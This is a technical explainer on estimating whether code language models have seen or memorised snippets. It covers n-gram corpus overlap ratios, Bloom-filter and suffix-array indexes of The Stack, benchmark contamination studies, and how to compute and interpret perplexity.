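# Measuring memorisation in code models with perplexity and n-gram overlap

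## What it means for a code model to have seen or memorised a snippet

A code language model is a neural network that continues text, and much of its training data is source code from public sites such as GitHub. Researchers use two methods to estimate whether a particular snippet was in that data and whether the model memorised any of it. They search the training data and count how much of the snippet appears word for word, or they run the model on the snippet and measure how well it predicts the code. Both measurements are easy to misread, largely because so much code looks like other code.

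The *snippet* is the piece of code under test, from a few lines to a whole file. The *training corpus* is the text and code that a model learned from, or the public part of it that outsiders can search.

### How a model assigns probabilities to code

Models work on tokens: short strings from a fixed vocabulary, such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a variable name. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole snippet s, made of tokens a₁ to aₙ, is the product of these steps, as Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, set it out:

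$$p(s) = p(a_1)\,p(a_2 \mid a_1)\,p(a_3 \mid a_1 a_2)\cdots p(a_n \mid a_1 \ldots a_{n-1})$$

Their example is a programmer who has typed `for(i=0;i<10`. Almost everyone continues with `;i++){`, so a good model gives those tokens high probabilities. The 2012 models estimated these probabilities by counting how often each token followed a given run of tokens in a corpus. A run of n consecutive units is an *n-gram*; the units here are tokens, but elsewhere they may be characters. Current models instead use a large network that takes in far more of the preceding text, but they still output probabilities for the next token.

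Training adjusts the network to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next in the corpus. A snippet in the corpus may therefore become more predictable to the model than it would otherwise have been. *Perplexity* is meant to detect this. It summarises the token probabilities in a single number, which is lower when the snippet is more predictable. Researchers also report the average negative log probability in bits per token. An average of b bits means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2ᵇ equally likely tokens.

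### The Stack, a corpus that outsiders can search

Most developers of commercial models don't release their training data. The Stack, a dataset released by the open research collaboration BigCode, is an exception. To build it, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) started from 220.92 million repository names in an archive of GitHub activity and copied 137.36 million of the repositories between November 2021 and June 2022. Owners had deleted some of the others or made them private. The copies held 51.76 billion files, of which only 5.28 billion were distinct. The team then kept only the files that occur in at least one repository with a permissive licence (one that puts few conditions on reuse), which left 3.1 terabytes in 30 programming languages.

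After exact copies were removed from BigCode's corpus, 38.6% of the permissively licensed files were still near-duplicates of other files, and they made up more than half the volume. BigCode published the corpus both with and without these near-duplicates.

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes the second version of The Stack, which is drawn mainly from Software Heritage, an archive of source code. This version adds files with no licence but still leaves out copyleft code, whose licences require derived works to carry the same terms. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) lists several editions of it, including one filtered set that covers more than 600 languages and another that covers 17. Saying that a file is in The Stack is therefore incomplete without naming the edition, since a file can be in one and missing from another. When BigCode dropped a file as a near-duplicate, an almost identical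 file remained in the dataset.

### Why anyone asks

One reason it matters whether a model has seen a snippet is that developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. If the problems and their solutions were in the training data, a high score may reflect recall. Having test material in the training data is called *contamination*. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that when outsiders tested GPT-4 on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, it solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. The sample is small and the newer problems may have been harder, but these factors alone can't easily explain a drop from all to none.

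Memorisation also matters for licensing. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), programmers alleged that the coding tools Copilot and Codex reproduced their code without attribution. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, accepted that they faced a substantial enough risk of injury to sue. But it upheld the dismissal of their claim under the statute that forbids stripping copyright information from works because, by the programmers' own account, the tools create new works that never contained that information. The court did not consider a separate theory about the training input, which it held they had forfeited. Training input and model output were separate legal questions in this case, and they also need different measurements.

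Leakage is another concern. Kocetkov and colleagues warn that personal information and malicious code in a corpus can resurface in a model's output. A company that left an internal repository public for a week has the same worry about its passwords and unreleased code.

### Three questions that people run together

A snippet is *seen* if it was in the training data, whether or not the model retained any of it. It is *memorised* only if the model predicts or reproduces it better than the same model would after training without it. When the model produces code from patterns it learned elsewhere, it has *generalised*.

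Even deciding whether a model has seen a snippet requires a rule for when two texts are the same. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) notes that most studies use some form of n-gram match, and that the lengths differ. OpenAI checked GPT-4's test material for shared runs of 50 characters, while Meta checked Llama 3's for runs of 8 tokens. A snippet can easily count as seen under one rule and unseen under the other.

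For the second question the usual test is completion. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied sequences from the training data for which a model, given the first 32 tokens, writes the next 32 exactly. They sorted these successes by likely cause:

- *Recitation* covers text with at least six copies in the corpus, such as software licences and web-page boilerplate.
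- *Reconstruction* covers text that follows a template, for example "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3", which a model can continue by counting.
- *Recollection* is the remainder: text that is neither heavily duplicated nor built on one of their simple templates.

Prashanth and colleagues classify a sequence as reconstruction if it follows a repeating or counting pattern. A model can reproduce such a sequence perfectly without ever having seen it, and they found reconstruction more often in code than in prose. They deliberately limited their templates to these two patterns, and much of the code they classified as recollection turned out to follow other kinds. The share of code that a model could infer from a pattern is therefore probably larger than their categories suggest.

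Liu and colleagues tested the third question directly. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, collected 50-token sequences whose second half the model completed exactly from the first, deleted those sequences from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some had near-duplicates left in the data, some survived as shorter fragments, and some were simple enough to guess. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure dropped to about 1%, which suggests that most of the 40% came from leftover near-copies and fragments. This matters a good deal for code, where near-copies are very common.

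Few outsiders can afford to train a large model twice, with and without a given snippet, so most work on the resulting difference in performance (counterfactual memorisation) uses substitutes. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) alter the prompt slightly, in ways a person would ignore, and measure how much worse the model's answers get. A large drop suggests memorisation, though they concede it can also mean that the model never learned the underlying pattern.

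### Evidence from the corpus and evidence from the model

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) use evidence from both the corpus and the model in *CODECLEANER*, a toolkit for rewriting contaminated code. They compute how much of a snippet also occurs in The Stack, as well as the model's perplexity on it and variants of that measure. For one function from scikit-learn, a popular Python library, the overlap with The Stack was 40.98%. The choice of evidence often depends on whether the training data is available. A method by Yang and colleagues, described in *Towards the Generalizability of Leveraging ChatGPT in APR via Self-enhancing* (2026), compares a model's output with the training data if possible and otherwise falls back on perplexity measures.

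The two kinds of evidence can disagree, and each combination has an ordinary explanation. The examples here are invented.

| | Predictable to the model | Not predictable to the model |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | A memorised file: a web-page template that thousands of repositories copy, from `<!DOCTYPE html>` to the last closing tag | A file seen once and not retained: one student's timetable script, with `def fix_rota(w, skip=(3, 11)):` |
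| Not in the corpus | A routine getter method in private code: `public int getKilnShelfCount() { return kilnShelfCount; }` | An unusual private function: `int h(int x) { return (x * 7919 ^ k[x % 13]) >> 3; }` |

The table's rows differ in corpus overlap and its columns in perplexity. The getter has low perplexity even though nobody has published a method about kiln shelves, because its name determines nearly every token after it. Low perplexity is therefore not proof that a snippet was in the training data. The student's script shows that high perplexity doesn't rule it out either.

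Combining n-gram overlap with perplexity doesn't settle whether a model has memorised a snippet either. Code that is both in the corpus and predictable includes memorised templates, but also many plain loops that the model would have predicted even if every copy of them had been missing from the corpus.

### Why code repeats itself

These problems are worse for code because it is less varied than prose. Hindle and colleagues trained simple token n-gram models on English and on ten Java projects, and tested each on held-out text from the same source. Cross-entropy for English was just under 8 bits per token, equivalent to choosing among about 250 equally likely tokens. For some of the Java it was below 2 bits, equivalent to choosing among fewer than four. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that code is generally 8 to 16 times more predictable than English, which corresponds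 to a gap of three to four bits.

Code is predictable partly because programming languages have few keywords and strict punctuation, which often make the next token obvious. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, found five programming languages more predictable than English. Under a small neural model, Java was about 4.3 bits lower than English and Haskell about 3.4. Grammar doesn't explain the whole difference, because code was still more repetitive than English after they removed keywords, operators and punctuation, leaving mostly names, types and literal values. They suspect that programmers stick to familiar forms because code is hard to read and write, and their evidence is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

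Some of the repetition is local to a project. Hindle and colleagues trained a separate model on each of ten Java projects and found that it always predicted held-out code from its own project better than code from the other nine. A model will therefore have lower perplexity on a new file if its training corpus included older files from the same project, even if the new file itself was not in the corpus.

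Repetition in code also inflates overlap. Gabel and Su (2010), in *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, measured how much of each of 6,000 open-source projects, 420 million lines in all, could be assembled from runs of tokens in the others. They excluded copied files, so the remaining overlap was mostly due to coincidence and shared habits. For runs of 6 tokens, about one line, the median project in C, C++ or Java was 55% to 70% covered by exact matches, and about 98% covered when identifiers were consistently renamed. At 20 tokens, exact coverage fell to between 3% and 10%, but coverage with renaming was still between 48% and 72%. At 77 tokens, exact coverage was 2% or less.

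A one-line match is almost worthless as evidence of copying, but a match of ten or more lines is meaningful evidence. The Stack is many times larger than Gabel and Su's collection, so chance matches should be even more common in it.

### What access each measurement needs

Measuring corpus overlap requires access to the training data. Zhang and colleagues looked at 30 developers' flagship models with results from before September 2024 and found only four with open training data, including StarCoder 2. Five more developers had published overlap statistics or filtering methods. Even when the data is open, Cao, Zhang and Cheung (2024) point out in *Concerned with Data Contamination?* that the size of a corpus makes a full search impractical, and that differences in file format and preprocessing can hide a match. For a closed model, people often search The Stack as a stand-in. A match shows that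 the code was public and could well have been collected. Failing to find a match is weaker evidence, because the developer may have gathered code from elsewhere.

Computing perplexity requires the probability the model assigns to each token of the snippet. Anyone who can download and run the model can get these probabilities. A tester who uses a company's API can get them only if the API returns probabilities for the text the tester supplies, not just for the tokens the model generates.

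A tester who can see only the model's output can still run completion tests. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) uses them for *membership inference*, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. The tester gives the model the opening of a document, samples several continuations and scores how closely each resembles the real one. This works with almost any model, but as Zhang and colleagues warn, a developer can fine-tune a model to avoid revealing its training data, and such tests may then find nothing.

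## Measuring how much of a snippet appears in the training corpus

When a training corpus is open, a tester can search it for the snippet. The usual result is the *corpus overlap ratio*, the share of the snippet covered by n-grams that also occur in the corpus. Cao and colleagues arrive at it in five steps:

1. Normalise the whitespace, so that differences in indentation don't break a match.
2. Cut the snippet into every possible run of n consecutive units. Their unit is the character and their n is 50.
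3. Look up each n-gram in an index of the corpus.
4. Mark every character that lies inside at least one n-gram found there.
5. Count the marked characters and divide by the length of the snippet, leaving whitespace out of both counts.

$$\text{corpus overlap ratio}=\frac{\text{non-whitespace characters inside a matching n-gram}}{\text{all non-whitespace characters in the snippet}}$$

Their worked example is `encode_data`, the scikit-learn function with the 40.98% overlap. It has 488 non-whitespace characters, and 200 of them lie inside matching n-grams (200/488 = 0.4098). The matches fall in two stretches, the opening lines and an if–else block further down, with an unmatched error message between them. The position of the matches is useful alongside the ratio, because two long unbroken stretches suggest that the corpus holds another version of the same function, whereas scattered short matches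 would suggest common phrases.

### How an index finds the matches

Cao and colleagues used an existing index, which Marone and Van Durme describe in *Data Portraits* (2023). It covers the roughly 800 GB of code from The Stack that BigCode used to train its 15.5-billion-parameter model StarCoder, but takes up only 26 GB because it doesn't store the text. Instead it uses a *Bloom filter*, a long row of bits that all start at zero. To add a string, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which turns the string into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To look up a string, it computes the same positions and checks that every bit there is one. This check always finds strings that were added, but it also gives a false match for any other string whose bits all happen to have been set by other strings.

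People who cite "50-gram overlap" don't always specify the unit. Marone and Van Durme's software can handle both characters and tokens, but the index of The Stack uses characters, as *StarCoder* (2023), BigCode's report on the model, confirms.

To save more space, Marone and Van Durme cut each document into tiles, consecutive blocks of 50 characters that don't overlap, and store only those. The query still uses every 50-character run in the snippet. A copied passage seldom begins where a tile begins, so some characters at each end usually go unmatched. A passage of at least 99 characters (2n − 1, where n = 50) always contains a whole tile, so it always produces a match. A passage of 50 to 98 characters may fall across a boundary and produce no match, and anything shorter than 50 can't match.

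This puts a ceiling on the ratio even when the whole snippet is in the corpus. For a snippet of N characters and tiles of n, averaged over all the ways the two can line up, Marone and Van Durme derive the expected number of matching tiles:

$$E(N,n)=\frac{N-n+1}{n}$$

Each tile covers n characters, so the expected coverage is N − n + 1 characters, or N − 49 for this index. A fully present snippet of 150 characters will average 67%, one of 500 characters 90% and one of 1,000 characters 95%. Cao and colleagues sampled 384 Python methods from The Stack and found a mean ratio of 87% and a median of 92%. Tiling could explain much of the shortfall, since the methods averaged about 21 lines and a fully present method of 600 characters would average 92%. Some of the methods may also be missing from the index, which covers only the part of The Stack used to train StarCoder. A fully present snippet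 will often have a ratio of around 90% with this tool.

False matches inflate the ratio. Marone and Van Durme designed for one false match per thousand lookups, and measured about 0.7 per thousand on newspaper text newer than the corpus. A 500-character snippet needs 451 lookups, so at the design rate more than a third of such snippets would contain at least one false match. Each one marks 50 characters, a tenth of the snippet. The remedy is to count only chains, in which one matching tile follows another at a distance of exactly 50 characters. The newspaper text produced no chains. However, this method also misses genuine copies of 60 or 70 characters, which can contain only one tile.

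Marone and Van Durme also tested whether the method can distinguish text that is in the corpus from text that isn't. They used their index of the Pile, an open 825 GiB corpus of text and code from 2020, and mixed passages from it with New York Times paragraphs from August 2023. They counted a passage as present if its longest match covered more than 90% of it, and this simple rule classified every passage correctly. But the test was easy because it included only complete copies and new prose, not edited copies.

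A Bloom filter can't show which file a match came from or how many copies there are. That requires an index that keeps the text. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min et al., 2024) uses a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of an n-gram sit next to each other in the list, so a binary search can find the first and last, and their positions give the count. This works for any n and includes copies that cross tile boundaries. Counting an n-gram in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

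The suffix array needs far more storage, at 7 bytes per token in the corpus (two for the token and five for its position). It also works in tokens, so each index suits only one tokeniser, and the team had to build a second index of the Pile for models with a different vocabulary. Their public indexes cover Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4. They don't cover The Stack, though the Pile has a large GitHub section. A successor, *Infini-gram mini* (2025), uses a related structure, the FM-index, from which it can also reconstruct the text around a match. Its developers used it to count contaminated benchmark entries in three corpora, and offer a web page where anyone can count a string's occurrences and retrieve the documents that contain it.

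"Am I in The Stack", a web page from BigCode, is much coarser. The user enters a GitHub username and chooses a version of the dataset, and the page lists the repositories under that name. The list can't reveal a copy of the snippet in someone else's repository, and it doesn't show whether a particular file survived filtering. Version 2 may also list repositories that are no longer on GitHub, because BigCode took the code from the Software Heritage archive. Some users said they had found private repositories in the list. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Reviewing your history of public GitHub repositories using ClickHouse*, thinks it far more likely that these were once public and that Software Heritage archived them then. A repository that was public for only a week could be listed for the same reason.

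### How the settings change the ratio

Here is an invented snippet of two lines:

```python
for i in range(n):
    total += x[i]
```

Suppose the only similar code in the corpus indents by two spaces instead of four and has `y[i]` where the snippet has `x[i]`. After normalisation, which reduces each run of whitespace to one space, the snippet has 32 characters, 26 of them non-whitespace. The 28 characters before the `x` match the corpus, and so do the last three, `[i]`. The table assumes an index that stores every n-gram, with no tiles.

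| n and unit | Whitespace | What the ratio counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 characters | Normalised | Non-whitespace characters | 25/26 = 96% |
| 20 characters | Normalised | Non-whitespace characters | 22/26 = 85% |
| 30 characters | Normalised | Non-whitespace characters | 0/26 = 0% |
| 20 characters | Left as it is | Non-whitespace characters | 15/26 = 58% |
| 20 characters | Normalised | All characters | 28/32 = 88% |
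| 20 characters | Normalised | Matching n-grams | 9/13 = 69% |
| 20 tokens | Normalised | Non-whitespace characters | 0/26 = 0% |

The measured overlap between the same snippet and corpus ranges from 0% to 96%. The 20-token result would be 0% even if the corpus held an exact copy, because the snippet has only 14 tokens, counting each name, operator and bracket as one. The Bloom filter for The Stack would also miss an exact copy, because the snippet is shorter than 50 characters.

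The choice of n matters most. Three-character n-grams such as `for` and `[i]` occur in practically any Python corpus, so a snippet can have 96% overlap at that length without being in the corpus. Marone and Van Durme found that, in a large part of the Pile, 79% of the 10-character n-grams they extracted also occurred elsewhere in that text, compared with 7.5% at 25 characters and 1.6% at 50. The rates for code alone are probably higher, because programs repeat one another so much.

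Short runs of tokens are no better. Liu, Min and colleagues took held-out text from the Pile and removed training documents that overlapped heavily with it. For more than 90% of the tokens in the held-out text, the preceding four tokens still appeared consecutively somewhere in the remaining training data. The longest preceding run that appeared there had a median length of six tokens.

Long n-grams, by contrast, can miss a copy that has one small edit. If the corpus contained the toy snippet with only `total` renamed to `acc`, the ratio would be 58% with 10-character n-grams and zero with 20-character ones. In real code, changing only the style of the variable names cut the overlap of `encode_data` from 41% to 21%.

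### Benchmark solutions in open corpora

Exact matching misses copies with renamed identifiers, so *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) searches for near matches. It looks for the reference solutions to two benchmarks, MBPP (500 test problems) and HumanEval (164), in which a model writes a short Python function from a description. The search covers the Python part of The Stack, which BigCode used to train the StarCoderBase models, and the GitHub part of the Pile, which other developers used to train Pythia and CodeGen-NL.

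Their surface-level search slid a window the length of the solution along the corpus, one character at a time. At each position they computed a similarity score from the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, with 100 for identical text. They then compared the 500 best matches for each problem using Dolos, a plagiarism detector for student programs. Dolos provides the semantic-level score by comparing the structure of the code and ignoring names and indentation. The final score is the higher of the two. It measures how similar the nearest program is to the solution, not the share of the solution's characters found in the corpus.

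Surface comparison and Dolos catch different copies. The Stack contained an almost identical, commented-out solution that scored 91 for surface similarity and 0 with Dolos. In another case, a function called `is_simple` had the same structure as the solution `test_distinct` but used different names, and it scored 79 for surface similarity and 93 with Dolos.

A solution counted as seen if its best score was 100. The table gives the share of such solutions and the accuracy of the largest model in each series. The last two columns compare the 10% of problems whose solutions had the closest matches in the corpus with the 10% whose solutions had the most distant matches.

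| Benchmark and model | Solutions seen | Accuracy on all problems | Accuracy without seen problems | Closest tenth | Most distant tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, StarCoderBase-15.5B | 20.8% | 41.6% | 33.8% | 72.0% | 22.0% |
| MBPP, Pythia-12B | 3.6% | 17.8% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 8.0% |
| MBPP, CodeGen-NL-16B | 3.6% | 19.6% | 18.4% | 48.0% | 6.0% |
| HumanEval, StarCoderBase-15.5B | 18.9% | 30.5% | 22.6% | 75.0% | 31.3% |
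| HumanEval, Pythia-12B | 12.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 56.3% | 0.0% |
| HumanEval, CodeGen-NL-16B | 12.2% | 14.6% | 8.3% | 62.5% | 0.0% |

BigCode had tried to remove both benchmarks from StarCoderBase's data by string matching, but about a fifth of the solutions still had a perfect match. Every model did much better on problems with close matches. A tenth of HumanEval is only about 16 problems, so those percentages are rough.

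Riddell and colleagues removed every problem with a match scoring above 80, which cut StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia on MBPP from 23.8 points to 13.9. They suggest that contamination may account for much of the difference between models. But the smaller lead is hard to interpret because they removed matches in The Stack for StarCoderBase and matches in the Pile for Pythia, so the two models were scored on different sets of problems.

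Some of the perfect matches are also not really copies. The solution `return (n % 10)`, which finds the last digit of a number, scored 100 against `return (b << 1)`, which shifts a number's bits to the left, because Dolos treats their structure as the same. Other matches are real but trivial, such as a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. The search can also underestimate exposure, because it covered only one solution per problem, and a model may have been trained on a different correct one or on the same one in another programming language.

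### How far difficulty explains the gap

Problems with matches in the training corpus may just be easier. A one-line function, for example, is easy to write and likely to appear somewhere on GitHub. Riddell and colleagues tested this by giving the problems with perfect matches in The Stack to CodeGen-NL, a model not trained on that dataset. If those problems were easy, CodeGen-NL should have done well on them too.

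On MBPP, StarCoderBase-15.5B solved 71.2% of the 104 problems with perfect matches in its training data and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL-16B did worse on the matched problems, solving 11.5% of them and 21.7% of the rest. Only two of the 104 also had perfect matches in the Pile, which CodeGen-NL was trained on, so it had probably seen few of the solutions. This is good evidence that StarCoderBase's higher score on the matched problems isn't explained by those problems being easier.

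On HumanEval, both models scored about 42 points higher on the 31 matched problems than on the rest. StarCoderBase scored 64.5% against 22.6%, and CodeGen-NL scored 48.4% against 6.8%. CodeGen-NL may have trained on some of these solutions, because 16 of the 31 problems also had matches in the Pile. The other 15 had matches only in The Stack, and the published totals imply that CodeGen-NL solved between three and seven of them. Even three would be 20%, about three times its rate on the problems with no match in The Stack. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the matched HumanEval problems were easier.

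Riddell and colleagues conclude that the link between similarity and accuracy is independent of difficulty. Their figures support this for perfect matches on MBPP but not on HumanEval, where difficulty could explain most of the gap. The comparison between the most and least similar tenths of problems doesn't control for difficulty on either benchmark, so difficulty could also explain some of those 32- to 62-point gaps.

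### Why a ratio can be too high or too low

Commonly copied text raises the ratio. A new file with 600 characters of standard licence header and 900 characters of original code would score about 40%, even if none of the original code had ever been published. *StarCoder* notes that BigCode's matching tool does not try to filter out common or generic code. Zhang and colleagues' examples of overlap between HumanEval and the Pile were a textbook definition of a prime number and the list `'zero': 0, 'one': 1, 'two': 2`, continued up to nine, neither of which reveals a solution. Testers should remove licence headers before measuring and read the remaining matches.

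An incomplete corpus lowers the ratio. The Bloom filter covers StarCoder's training data, from which BigCode had removed benchmark problems. That corpus is right for questions about StarCoder, but a team training another model on the original Stack may have left those problems in. Developers also collect code from blogs and forums, which no index of GitHub covers. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne et al., 2024) adds that test problems can leak indirectly, through synthetic training data. N-gram matching misses paraphrases and translations into another programming language even when the corpus is complete.

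A high ratio also doesn't show that the model retained anything. One MBPP problem asks for the sum n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) and so on. Riddell and colleagues found ten or more perfect matches for the solution in The Stack, at least one with the same function name, `sum_series`. StarCoderBase still got it wrong, writing a loop that adds up every number below n. The researchers suggest the hard part was understanding the description, which the copies in the corpus may not have included.

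### The case for developers reporting overlap

Since outsiders can't search private training data, Zhang and colleagues argue that developers who publish results on a public test should also publish the test's overlap with their training data, or release the data. They compare this to the confidence intervals statisticians attach to their estimates.

They see the alternatives as useful but insufficient. A private test set requires everyone to trust the organisation that holds it. A newly written test is safe only until developers train on data collected after its release. Test designers can add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers filter the test out of their data, but people often copy the problems without the marker.

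Zhang and colleagues' 2024 review found that 21 of 30 developers had not reported enough about the overlap between their training and test data. Google gave too little detail about its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the other 20 published no analysis. Three of the nine that passed supplied information only after Zhang and colleagues contacted them. The standard was also low, since the review didn't assess whether a developer's method was any good. The team proposed a common protocol with shared benchmarks and scripts. Writer, Meta and Cohere were interested, but few others were, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of incentives.

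Two developers' figures are hard to compare without a common protocol, because each depends on settings like those in the toy example. A useful report would include at least the n-gram length, the unit, the normalisation and the denominator. It would also include the stages of training covered, because test problems can enter the training data during fine-tuning as well as through the original corpus.

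Marone and Van Durme propose that a developer could publish a Bloom filter of its private training data, which would let anyone check any snippet against the data using the same settings. The filter contains no readable text, though someone who can guess a passage can confirm that it is in the data. They also warn that people could use a public matching tool to disguise copying, by altering a model's output until nothing matches.

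## Computing the perplexity of a snippet

A corpus search shows whether a snippet was there to be learned. To measure how predictable the snippet is to a model, a tester runs the model on it and reads off the probability of each token that actually comes next. The *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) is the average of minus the logarithm of these probabilities, and *perplexity* is the exponential of the NLL:

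$$\text{NLL}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(a_i\mid a_1\ldots a_{i-1})\qquad\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{\text{NLL}}$$

A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the negative log-likelihood (NLL), so a snippet made up entirely of such tokens has an NLL of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Suppose a function ends with the invented line `return self.kiln_w`, which a model cuts into five tokens:

| Token | Probability | −ln(probability) | Share of total |
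|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.9 | 0.105 | 3.1% |
| `self` | 0.8 | 0.223 | 6.6% |
| `.` | 0.95 | 0.051 | 1.5% |
| `kiln` | 0.5 | 0.693 | 20.5% |
| `_w` | 0.1 | 2.303 | 68.2% |

The negative log-likelihoods of the five tokens sum to 3.376, so the mean is 3.376/5 = 0.675 and the perplexity is exp(0.675) = 1.96. A model that gave two tokens equal probability at every step would have a perplexity of 2.

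The last token contributes more than two thirds of the total. Without it, the perplexity would be 1.31. If its probability were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the perplexity would be 3.11.

Perplexity is just as uneven across the tokens of real code. In *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026) scored 50 Java methods with an open code model and grouped the tokens by role, such as variable names or literal values. In a typical group, the token at the 95th percentile had about 75 times the perplexity of the median token. The spikes often fell on rare names and unusual literals, but also on type names and separators. In *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025) show a short snippet with an average perplexity of 20 in which one token reached 2,661. It's worth printing the token values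 before interpreting the average.

Perplexity is computed from the average of the logarithms. Averaging the five tokens' separate perplexities (1/0.9, 1/0.8 and so on) gives 3.08 instead of 1.96, because the last token then dominates even more. In some papers, "log-perplexity" means the sum over all tokens, which grows with the length of the snippet.

### Getting the token probabilities

With a downloaded model this is easy, and the model doesn't have to generate anything.

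Commercial interfaces are much more restrictive. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) used only open models because computing NLL is "generally not possible with closed-source models". OpenAI's older Completions interface was an exception because it could return probabilities for text the user supplied. But OpenAI labelled it "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new public models for it. A post on the company's developer forum, *Deprecation notice*, lists 28 September 2026 as the shutoff date for babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had named as replacements for its earlier completion models.

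As of 2025, OpenAI's Chat Completions and Google's Gemini interfaces returned probabilities only for tokens the model generated, and Anthropic's returned none. Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, returned probabilities for the tokens in supplied text. Providers change these options, so a tester should check the current documentation.

### How much context each token gets

A function scored on its own will usually have a higher perplexity than the same function scored after the code that precedes it in the file. The model predicts better with more of that code, which introduces the imports, the class and many of the variable names. Either method is defensible, but the tester must use the same one for every snippet in a comparison.

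A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so the tester has to split a long file into windows. If the limit is 1,000 tokens and the tester cuts a 3,000-token file into three separate windows, tokens 1,001 and 2,001 have no context. The usual solution is to overlap the windows. With a step, or *stride*, of 500 tokens, the second window covers tokens 501 to 1,500, but only the last 500 count towards the score, so each scored token has at least 500 tokens before it.

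In an example from Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 19.64 on a test text with separate windows of 1,024 tokens, and 16.53 on the same text with overlapping windows and a stride of 512. A smaller stride gives every token more context but takes longer to compute, and Hugging Face recommends a large stride as a compromise.

The opening tokens have little context under any of these schemes. A model can't give a probability for the first token unless the software puts a start marker before it. Rong and colleagues found larger spikes near the start of snippets in every model they compared, though the size of the effect varied.

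Some researchers therefore leave the opening tokens out of the score. *Ask a Local* (2025), which uses perplexity to detect false statements in model output, excludes up to five opening tokens when it puts different models' scores on a common scale. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues, 2025) uses windows of 2,048 tokens with a stride of 512 and treats the first 512 tokens of a file purely as context. If a file is shorter than 2,048 tokens, it leaves the first half unscored. That is reasonable for comparing languages, but it would score a 60-token function on only its last 30 tokens. For short snippets, dropping a handful of opening tokens is probably better.

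### Which tokens to count

Licence headers should be removed before scoring, as they should before a corpus search, because a long, familiar header can make an unpredictable snippet look predictable. In an invented example, 150 tokens of original code with a mean NLL of 1.2 have a perplexity of 3.32. Adding a 150-token header with a mean NLL of 0.05 lowers the overall mean to 0.625 and the perplexity to 1.87. Headers of that length are common in real files.

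Ordinary comments have less effect on the average. Kotti and colleagues scored 1,516 files with and without the comments in the body of the code. For the typical file, comments raised perplexity by 0% to 0.96%, depending on the model. Comments can still be useful evidence, because a strangely worded comment that a model predicts well is more suspicious than a well-predicted loop. One detection method in *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (2026) gives extra weight to comments, long identifiers and string literals for much the same reason.

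Brackets, colons and indentation lower the average NLL. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs*, examined 2,000 Python functions and found that syntax required or strongly suggested 38.4% of the tokens. If those tokens had an NLL of zero, a function with an average NLL of 0.5 would average 0.81 on the remaining tokens. Many nested brackets can therefore make a model seem more familiar with a piece of code than it is.

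The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, also affects how much indentation changes the mean NLL. Suppose a line has eight leading spaces and ten other tokens whose losses add up to 10. If the tokeniser treats the spaces as one token with almost no loss, the mean NLL is 10/11 = 0.91. If it makes each space a separate token, again with almost no loss, the mean NLL is 10/18 = 0.56, though the code itself is equally hard to predict in both cases.

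### Short snippets

Scores are noisier for short snippets. A single token with a probability of 0.001 adds 0.35 to the average NLL of a 20-token snippet, but only 0.007 to that of a 1,000-token file. Short snippets also contain a larger share of opening tokens, which raises their average NLL.

Snippet length may explain an odd result from Li and colleagues, who compared 1,000 functions from the Pile with 1,000 published after the models they tested. The seen functions should have had lower losses, but with each of four models trained on the Pile, the unseen function had the lower loss in 56% to 67% of seen–unseen pairs. The seen functions averaged 14 lines and the unseen ones 25, so the models had more context when predicting the unseen functions. Length may not be the whole explanation, because the unseen functions also came from popular recent repositories and may have been more conventional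 in style.

Kotti and colleagues found no reliable link between file size and perplexity. However, they compared the medians of only 14 languages, and they did not score the start of each file, which had already removed much of the likely effect. Anyone comparing seen and unseen snippets should match them for length.

### Comparing models with different tokenisers

Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the tokeniser makes. Here are two imaginary models scoring the same 120-byte snippet:

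| | Tokens | Total loss | NLL | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 2.12 | 0.36 |
| Model B | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 2.72 | 0.36 |

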